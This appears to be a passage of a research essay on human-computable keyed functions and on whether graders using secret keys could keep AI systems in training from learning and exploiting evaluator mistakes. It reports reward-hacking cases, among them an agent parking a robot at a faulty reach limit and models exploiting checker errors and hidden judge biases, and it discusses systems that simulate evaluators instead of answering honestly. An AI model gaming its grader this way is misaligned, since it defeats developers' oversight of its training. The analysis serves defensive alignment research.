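steps. If the intermediate result and the answer are both single digits, the exponent is k/2, so the imitator in effect has to guess only half of the secret.

Asghar and colleagues proposed a procedure that gives the user more to remember. She moves forward through a grid of 200 cells by the digits in her secret cells, then answers with the digit in the cell where she stops. The intermediate result now has 200 possible values, so the exponent rises to about 0.78k. She also makes no deliberate mistakes. For a secret about the size of the Coke machine's, they calculate that their own attack takes about 2^61 steps and estimate that a login takes 213 seconds. They didn't test the procedure on users.

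### Passwords from a memorized mapping

*Towards Human Computable Passwords* (Blocki, Blum and colleagues, 2014) describes functions that also need no deliberate mistakes. The user memorizes a random digit for each of n images. A computer, which doesn't have to keep anything secret, shows her some of the images, and she calculates a new digit from the digits she memorized for them. She repeats this with other sets of images to get a longer password.

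Each challenge has ten images in slots numbered 0 to 9, followed by k₁ pointer images and k₂ further images. The user adds the digits of the pointer images, modulo 10, to get a slot number. She then adds the digit of the image in that slot to the digits of the k₂ further images, again modulo 10.

For example, let k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 3. If the pointer image is a horse and its memorized digit is 7, she looks at slot 7, which shows a lighthouse. The lighthouse has the digit 4, and the three further images have the digits 8, 5 and 6. The total is 23, so she answers 3. This takes five recalls, one lookup and three additions, for a total of nine operations. In general, an answer takes 2k₁ + 2k₂ + 1 operations, and she never has to hold more than three items in mind.

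Blocki and colleagues conjecture that an efficient imitator needs about n^s examples to learn the mapping, where s is the smaller of k₁ + 1 and (k₂ + 1)/2. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this gives the following figures for 100 images:

| k₁ | k₂ | Operations per digit | s | Examples, n^s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 1,000,000 |

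The two parts of s correspond to different attacks. Blocki and colleagues prove the limit (k₂ + 1)/2 for statistical attackers, which learn only from functions or averages of individual examples. The final sum has k₂ + 1 terms, so an imitator who knows the digits of any k₂ images learns nothing about the answer, because at least one term is unknown and equally likely to be any digit. Long parities have the same property.

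The limit k₁ + 1 comes from Gaussian elimination, which isn't a statistical method. Suppose k₁ = 1 and the imitator has 10,000 examples. The horse is the pointer in about 100 of them. The imitator tries each of the ten possible digits for the horse. Each guess determines which slot the horse points to, so each of the 100 answers becomes a sum of four images' digits. These equations are about enough to solve for the 100 unknown digits. With two pointer images, only about one example in 10,000 has the same pair in the same order, so the imitator needs about a million examples to get 100 equations.

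Neither result rules out a better attack that nobody has found. But if the conjecture is true, an imitator with too few examples can't predict answers even slightly better than chance. Blocki and colleagues prove that any such advantage would let it recover an approximation of the mapping.

Blocki and colleagues also tested the functions with a general-purpose constraint solver. Given 10,000 examples and 2.5 days on a desktop computer, it failed to find the digits for 100 images, both with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 3 and with k₁ = k₂ = 2. This is weak evidence of security, because elimination should work on the first function with about 10,000 examples. The researchers also offered prizes of $20 for breaking particular instances, and nobody had claimed one by the 2016 version of the paper.

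Like the noisy parity login, this procedure is secure only if the imitator can't choose the challenges. An imitator that could choose them could replace one of the k₂ images with another and see how much the answer changed. The change is the difference between the two images' digits, so 99 replacements would reveal the whole mapping except for a constant added to every digit.

### Why human computation needs exact numbers

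The figures of 10,000 and a million examples are much less reliable than they look. The theorem for statistical attackers divides n by its logarithm before raising the result to the power s. With natural logarithms and 100 images, this reduces 10,000 to about 470 and a million to about 10,000. The theorem then multiplies these numbers by a constant it doesn't specify.

Elimination also needs fewer examples if the imitator guesses more digits. With one pointer image, it can pick five images and try all 100,000 combinations of their digits. It can then use every example in which any of the five is the pointer, so roughly 2,000 examples are enough to find most of the mapping. Each combination takes about a million steps to check, so a laptop could finish in minutes. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because guessing a fixed number of digits reduces the number of examples only by a constant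 factor, but a factor of five matters at the sizes a person can manage.

Blum and Vempala (2020) reject asymptotic bounds for human computation in *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model*. Theorists prefer polynomial running times because any exponential eventually becomes larger, but a person may never handle an input long enough for this to matter. For inputs of up to 25 characters, the exponential 10^(x/10) is smaller than the linear function 10(x + 10). People also don't get faster over time as computers do. Even combining two easy calculations may be impossible, because the person may have nowhere to store the result of the first.

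Blum and Vempala therefore set explicit limits:

- **Short-term memory** holds two or three items, such as a digit and the person's place in the question. Psychologists often give a figure of about seven, but Blum and Vempala found only two or three usable during a calculation.
- **Preparation** takes at most two hours over the person's lifetime. This covers learning the procedure, memorizing the key and rehearsing it, since long-term memory is slow to fill but quick to consult.
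- **Each answer** takes at most one minute, without paper or a device.
- **The adversary** knows the procedure but not the key, and can run a computer for at most 10^24 steps. This is about eight times what the fastest supercomputer of December 2018 could do in a week.

They then count operations exactly or almost exactly. Moving to the next letter, looking up a memorized digit and producing a one-digit sum each count as one operation.

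An adversary with 10^24 steps could attack the image functions by guessing the digits of 18 images and running elimination on each of the 10^18 combinations. This attack would need about 560 examples for the function with one pointer image and about 3,200 for the function with two. A better attack might need fewer, so these figures are upper limits on the functions' security. Against this adversary, the one-pointer function would be safe for at most about 56 ten-digit passwords.

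Simpler procedures are safe for far fewer passwords. In one of Blum and Vempala's examples, the user memorizes a random digit for each letter and replaces each letter of a website's name with its digit. An imitator that has seen the passwords for earlier names containing every letter of a new name can work out the new password exactly. This takes 6.2 passwords on average for random English words and 6.6 for the 500 most visited websites.

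Another procedure, called Skip to My Lou, hides part of the calculation. The user starts with the digit for the last letter, then goes through the name from the beginning, adding each letter's digit modulo 10. She writes down the running total only when it is below 5. If each letter's digit is the last digit of its position in the alphabet, GMAIL becomes 7, 3, 1, 9 and 2. The running totals are 9, 2, 3, 2 and 4, so she writes 2324. A name of n letters takes 5n + 3 units.

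Blum and Vempala adapted this into a candidate pseudorandom generator that a person can run mentally. It stretches a short string of random digits into a longer one by passing through the string several times. They have no proof that the output looks random, even under a reasonable assumption, and they show that one version is insecure when it stretches ten digits to twenty. An attacker can guess which of about 40 running totals the person wrote down. Each guess turns the output into linear equations, and the attack takes at most 10^16 steps, or about 28 hours at the speed they assume for a laptop. For strings of twenty digits, there are about 10^23 guesses, so this attack would exceed the limit of 10^24 steps. It is an open question whether a faster attack exists.

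### How well people manage

The evidence on effort is strongest for the easiest functions. In *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2017) taught crowd workers to convert website names into passwords by replacing each letter with another. One group memorized a random consonant for each of 20 letters. The other group memorized three words and replaced each letter with the next consonant after its first appearance in those words. With "adjust flight computer", for example, A becomes D and M becomes P. Both groups added a fixed ending to every password.

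| | Random letters | Three words |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to learn and memorize | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Time for an eight-character password | 19 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct within three tries | 98% | 91% |
| Started the study | 32 people | 34 people |
| Finished after about a month | 12 people | 14 people |
| Used no reminder of the key in the last session | 25% | 42% |

The success rates overstate what participants could do from memory, because they could press a button to see their key at any time, without penalty. Four days after training, only 31% of the random-letter group could write down at least 18 of their 20 letters from memory, while 70% of the three-word group remembered all their words. Samadi and colleagues counted only the people who finished the study and used no reminder in the last session, and estimate that at least 9% of those who started could use the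 random letters and at least 18% could use the three words. The true figures are probably higher, since people may drop out for other reasons or press the button when they don't need it.

These letter replacements are easy to imitate, so the study shows only that some people can memorize a key and apply it. Blum and Vempala estimate that the random-letter version is safe against an attacker who has seen about seven passwords, and the three-word version against one who has seen three or four.

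The timings for the image functions come from Jeremiah Blocki, who helped design them, so other people would probably be slower. He memorized digits for 100 images in about two hours, and after practice he could do a nine-operation calculation in 7.5 seconds. At that speed, a ten-digit password would take 75 seconds and a 15-operation answer about 12.5 seconds. No study has measured how accurately ordinary users compute these functions.

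The Coke machine trial remains the best evidence that people other than the designers can compute a function based on noisy parity. But its users were volunteers from a computer science department. Hopper and Blum suggest only that about a tenth of the population could complete one of their procedures within five minutes, with at least an 80% chance of success.

### What ordinary grading lacks

A login needs several answers so that an impostor can't get in by guessing, but a pass-or-fail verdict would need only one. Blocki's timings suggest that a practised person could compute such a verdict faster than they could read most essays. Speed is therefore not the reason to doubt that human graders compute functions like these.

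A more important obstacle is the key, which the user gets from a random source and spends up to two hours memorizing. An examiner's standards come instead from instruction and experience, which other people share. An examiner is also unlikely to pick up a suitable rule by accident, since people find even a parity of three features hard to learn from examples.

Even an examiner who had memorized a key would have to apply it deliberately. A person logging in follows a fixed sequence of recalls and additions, and one slip usually changes the answer. An examiner who forms an overall impression of an essay doesn't follow such a sequence, and a weighted sum can usually predict much of her judgment. The image functions also require a random selection of images, and noisy parity requires a random string. An essay is neither, so the examiner would first need a rule for converting it into suitable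 digits.

A trained person can therefore compute a function that researchers believe is hard to learn from random examples, at least when the function has enough features. Doing so takes training, a memorized key and deliberate arithmetic, none of which is part of ordinary grading, so a human grader would have to adopt such a function on purpose.

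## Graders given a secret key on purpose

A program can apply a keyed rule far more easily than a person can, and a developer could add one to an automated grader with a few lines of code. The main reason to do so is that an AI system trained on a grader's verdicts may learn the grader's mistakes. If a key made those mistakes impossible to predict, perhaps the system could raise its score only by doing better work.

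### Learnable mistakes

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of ARC, an AI alignment research group, described the underlying problem in 2021. A model that predicts what a camera will show may contain information that someone has tampered with the camera, and the problem is how to train the model to report this. Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically. An AI system receives some information and a question about a fact Y, and gives an answer D. The evaluator makes its best guess, E, from what it can observe. The system's reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An honest system gives the answer it believes is most probable, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator will think is correct.

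Formally, an evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training, the most probable value of Y differs from the most probable value of E, given the system's information. Suppose an engineer checks a system's answers about whether programs are correct. For one program, the system's information implies a 90% chance of a bug but a 70% chance that the engineer will think the program is correct. The answer "correct" then earns a reward 70% of the time, and "incorrect" only 30%. The proof of the theorem is little more than this comparison, because a system that always maximizes its reward has to give the answer the evaluator is most likely to think is right.

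Random mistakes, by contrast, don't change which of two possible answers has the higher expected score unless they occur at least half the time. Suppose the engineer can always tell whether there is a bug but gives the opposite verdict on a random 10% of programs. The chance that the engineer calls this program correct is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so "incorrect" is still the better answer. Friedl and colleagues note that noisy mistakes may leave the incentive for honesty in place. A key therefore looks useful, because it can produce mistakes that seem random to anyone who doesn't have it.

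The theorem applies only to "robustly capable" systems, which choose the best policy under every change to their environment. It holds for almost all environments with one answer and one reward, if the best policy depends on the environment and the answer affects nothing else that influences the reward. The system and the developers must also describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues call it overly optimistic to assume that the evaluator's guesses come from a correct model of the world.

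The theorem doesn't settle whether a key would help, because the definition of "learnable" allows unlimited examples and computation, and the theorem assumes that the system perfectly uses its model of the world. An ideally capable system can predict every keyed mistake if the key is a fixed part of the environment, but the same mistakes count as noise if the mathematical model treats the key as an unknown random quantity. A real system may have seen enough verdicts to determine the key in principle and still be unable to find it, so whether a key helps in practice depends on what an efficient learner can do.

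Real systems also have to discover a mistake before they can exploit it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used to train language models. They conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes an error that an agent found. The evaluator treated everything within a fixed distance of a robot arm's base as reachable. The agent learned to park the robot at that limit, where the arm couldn't reach the object. Hundreds of recorded successes were within a millimeter of the limit.

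Friedl and colleagues' companion theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other kinds of items. Telling the truth and matching the evaluator then produce the same answers during training, so a training method that accepts any robustly capable system may produce either an evaluation simulator or an honest system. A key doesn't remove this risk because the training verdicts contain no mistakes to hide. If the developer added keyed mistakes, a system that predicted the evaluator's original judgment, before the key changed it, would still score as well as an honest one.

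### A rubric with secret weights

The simplest secret is a private set of weights. Suppose a grader scores each essay on ten known criteria, multiplies each score by a secret weight, and passes the essay if the total is high enough. If the grader publishes the totals, ten suitably varied essays give ten equations, and the imitator can solve them for the weights.

Pass-or-fail verdicts contain less information but are still enough. The imitator can treat each essay as a point in a space with one dimension per criterion, and choose the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between passes and fails. At most 11 essays determine this boundary, and removing any of the others doesn't move it. After m verdicts, the boundary can be wrong about a new essay only if that essay would be among the 11 that determine the boundary for all m + 1. The expected error is therefore at most 11/(m + 1), which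 falls to 5% after about 220 verdicts. If the imitator knows only that the criteria are among 100 candidates, the same argument gives about 2,000 verdicts.

The weights of a secret rubric are a key in a loose sense, since they are unknown and have many possible values. But the rubric isn't a hard function, because the criteria with large weights usually correlate with the verdict, and a system in training can discover these correlations from its rewards alone. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers gave judges eight hidden biases and trained models on their verdicts. The models began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to find biases that were less related to the task. Secrecy can therefore delay exploitation, and some biases may go unexploited for a whole training run, but nothing makes them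 hard to learn in the cryptographic sense.

### A keyed flip

A grader can include a real pseudorandom function by using it to decide which verdicts to reverse:

1. Reach an honest verdict on the item.
2. Combine the item with a secret key to compute a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1.
3. Reverse the verdict if the number is below 0.1.

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) built a system of this kind, *DAWN*, to protect image classifiers and other models that customers use over the internet. It computes the number with HMAC, a standard way of combining a key with a hash function, and returns a wrong answer when the number is below a chosen threshold. The system is meant to trace copies rather than prevent them. An imitator trained on the answers also memorizes the wrong ones, so the owner can later test a suspected copy on those items. *DAWN* changed less than 0.5% of the responses,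 and the protected model lost between 0.03% and 0.5% of its accuracy.

Preventing imitation is harder. Suppose a grader uses its secret key to reverse 10% of its verdicts, and no item occurs twice. An efficient learner can't distinguish these reversals from random label noise, so it can learn any standard that is efficiently learnable at a noise rate of 10%. The proof is the same kind of reduction as before. If an efficient program can compute the verdicts before reversal, a learner that succeeded with random reversals but failed with keyed ones would break the pseudorandom function.

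The flips reduce correlations between features and verdicts to 80% of their former size, so an imitator that relies on those correlations needs about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many examples. The increase would be far larger if the honest standard were a long parity, because the flips would turn it into noisy parity. Ordinary graders are unlikely to have such a standard.

An imitator that learned the standard perfectly would match 90% of the published verdicts, and no efficient imitator could do appreciably better. An imitator that got a fraction e of the honest verdicts wrong would match 0.9 − 0.8e of the published ones, or 86% when e is 5%. The copy could grade better than the original, as a formula fitted to an expert's judgments can outperform the expert, because it would leave out the flips. The flips would also hurt users of the original, since one good essay in ten would fail.

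### Repeated and altered items

The condition that items don't repeat is important. The same item must always get the same verdict, or an imitator could submit it many times and take the majority. But the imitator may be able to get around this with a trivial change, such as an added comma, which produces a new pseudorandom number. If it submits five versions of an essay and takes the majority verdict, the chance that the flips mislead it falls from 10% to about 0.9%.

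The grader can respond by treating similar items as one item. According to *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), DAWN first applies a function that gives the same output for an input and a slightly altered version of it, then computes the keyed number from that output. All five versions of the essay would then get the same flip. But an imitator that had seen one flipped verdict could then predict the verdict on every close variant. The developer has to choose between flips that differ across similar items and flips that can be learned from them.

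Question-answer pairs also repeat in ordinary training. If a system answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions many times, it can memorize which wrong answers the grader rewards, and the flips then act as a fixed set of wrong labels instead of fresh noise.

### The effect on training

A system trained on the keyed verdicts receives a weaker signal. If the honest grader is always right, good work now passes 90% of the time and bad work 10%, so the average reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8. In general, the gap equals

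1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate),

where a false positive is bad work that passes and a false negative is good work that fails. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of training and concludes that the index determines the direction of learning. When it is positive, noise mainly makes learning slower and doesn't change where it leads.

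Anyone who knows the flip rate can also restore the average reward without the key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one such correction. For a 10% flip rate, it replaces a reward of r with (r − 0.1)/0.8, so a pass counts as 1.125 and a fail as −0.125. Good work then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and bad work averages 0.

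Experiments with random flips show how much this noise harms training, and keyed flips on items that don't repeat should have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi report that the language model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers, which is closer to a keyed flip, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A 10% flip would probably be tolerable for many models, though it would lower their scores.

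### Why systematic errors survive

A keyed flip hides only the part of the verdict that carries no information about quality. If flips were noticeably more common on good work than on bad, an observer who could judge the work could partly predict them, so they would not be pseudorandom. A grader with private information about an item, such as the teacher who knows the prime factors of N, can give verdicts that are both informative and unpredictable, but most graders have no such information.

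The grader's systematic errors are in the other part of the verdict, and the key leaves them as learnable as before. Suppose a grader always passes good essays, and passes bad ones only if they contain a certain stock phrase. With 10% of verdicts reversed, a bad essay passes 90% of the time with the phrase and 10% without it. Adding the phrase now raises the chance of passing by 80 percentage points instead of 100, but writing a good essay raises it by the same amount. In the robot example, parking at the false limit of the arm's reach would still have been the best policy.

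Reversing more verdicts would not solve the problem. The honest answer becomes the best guess of the verdict on items the grader gets wrong only if the grader reverses more than half of its verdicts on those items. A grader that can't tell which items those are would have to reverse more than half of all its verdicts, and the honest answer would then no longer be the best guess on the items it had judged correctly.

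### Keying which items get a close look

A grader may do better to use a key to choose which essays to examine closely. Suppose a quick check accepts the stock phrase but a slow check doesn't, and the grader uses the key to select a fraction p of essays for the slow check. An essay that relies on the phrase then passes with probability 1 − p.

| Essay | Quick check only | 10% keyed flip | Slow check on 10% | Slow check on 60% |
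|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Bad, without the phrase | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Bad, with the phrase | 100% | 90% | 90% | 40% |

Unlike the flip, this gives good work a higher average reward than the phrase. But a system that can write a good essay only with probability q will still get more reward on average from the phrase when 1 − p is greater than q. Adding a penalty L for being caught lowers the phrase's average reward to (1 − p) − pL. If the system can't write good essays and the grader checks 10% of essays, the penalty has to be more than nine times the reward for a pass to make the phrase's average reward negative.

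In Friedl and colleagues' model, the reward depends only on whether the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, with no extra penalty. The evaluator's mistakes stay learnable unless it closely examines at least half of the items its quick check gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on simple arithmetic. A model trained with an accurate checker solved 85.6% of the problems. When the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", the figure fell to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time.

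Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with a fully reliable one on some training steps. Using the reliable checker on every tenth step helped with milder errors, but preventing collapse required it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. The reliable checks came at regular intervals instead of on items chosen with a secret key, and the tasks were artificial, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much close checking a real grader would need.

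The benefit comes from the slow check, which adds information about quality. The key only makes the selection unpredictable, and tossing a coin for each essay would do that too. Unlike a coin toss, a key prevents anyone from resubmitting the same essay until it avoids the slow check, although a slightly altered essay would get a new draw. Any errors that the slow check shares remain fully learnable.

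### Keying the errors themselves

Another reply is that the grader could make only its errors pseudorandom. To do this, it would have to identify its errors, and it could then correct them instead.

The reply is hardly stronger if the grader has only a rough idea of where it errs. Suppose it knows that its verdicts on essays about a certain subject are right with probability a. Its accuracy on those essays is a if it keeps the verdicts, 1 − a if it reverses them all, and 50% if it replaces them with keyed coin tosses. The coin tosses are never more accurate than the better of the other two options. When a is 30%, for example, reversing the verdicts makes them right 70% of the time.

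Coin tosses could still improve the incentives. If each of those essays had a 50% chance of passing, a system would gain nothing from exploiting an error on them, or from writing them well. The developer could get the same result without a key by excluding the subject from training.

### Whether a model judge can compute a keyed function

A language-model judge that can run code can compute a keyed function exactly by calling a standard library. The developer can also have the surrounding software reverse the verdicts without involving the model. Szyller and colleagues explain that research on backdoors shows a model's maker can also hide a rule in the model itself.

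Without code, the task is much harder. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) include hashing in a benchmark of tasks that may need a tool. They say a model may have memorized the hash of a common word such as "hello" but can't compute hashes of new strings. Without tools, six open models solved an average of 15.5% of the benchmark's hardest tasks. That figure is weak evidence of whether a model could carry out a hash function it knows, because it covers 18 kinds of task and the hardest hashing tasks use invented algorithms that the models couldn't know.

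Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested this directly with MD5, an old hash function. Hashing a short text takes 64 rounds, each of which updates four 32-bit numbers. The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a separate tool for each basic operation. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and carry the numbers from one call to the next. In 105 runs with one hosting company, it produced 21 correct hashes and 13 wrong ones. The other 71 runs, including some the researchers aborted, produced no hash. With a second company, none of 73 runs was correct. Most wrong hashes came from misplacing or miscopying a number, or from skipping or repeating a step. When the model couldn't see its earlier reasoning, runs usually failed within the first 24 calls.

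In a stricter version, other copies of the same model did the arithmetic instead of the tools, attempting each operation three times and taking the majority answer. Pai and Xian report that the models could compute the whole hash this way, with no program supplying any values, but they give no success rate.

HMAC with MD5, a keyed function, needs about four times as many steps as a single hash even for a short text, so a model that completed one hash correctly 62% of the time, as in the 34 completed runs, would succeed about 15% of the time. Hashing a 3,000-character essay would take more than 9,000 calls, and at the same error rate per call the model would almost never succeed. A wrong hash looks as random as a correct one, so the judge would still reverse about 10% of its verdicts, but it would reverse different ones on each reading instead of consistently following the key.

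These results come from one model that uses only about 5.5 billion of its parameters per token, and stronger models would probably do better. A judge could also use a simpler function. Functions that people can compute with a memorized mapping take about nine operations per digit, far fewer than the 196 calls gpt-oss-120b sometimes completed without a mistake.
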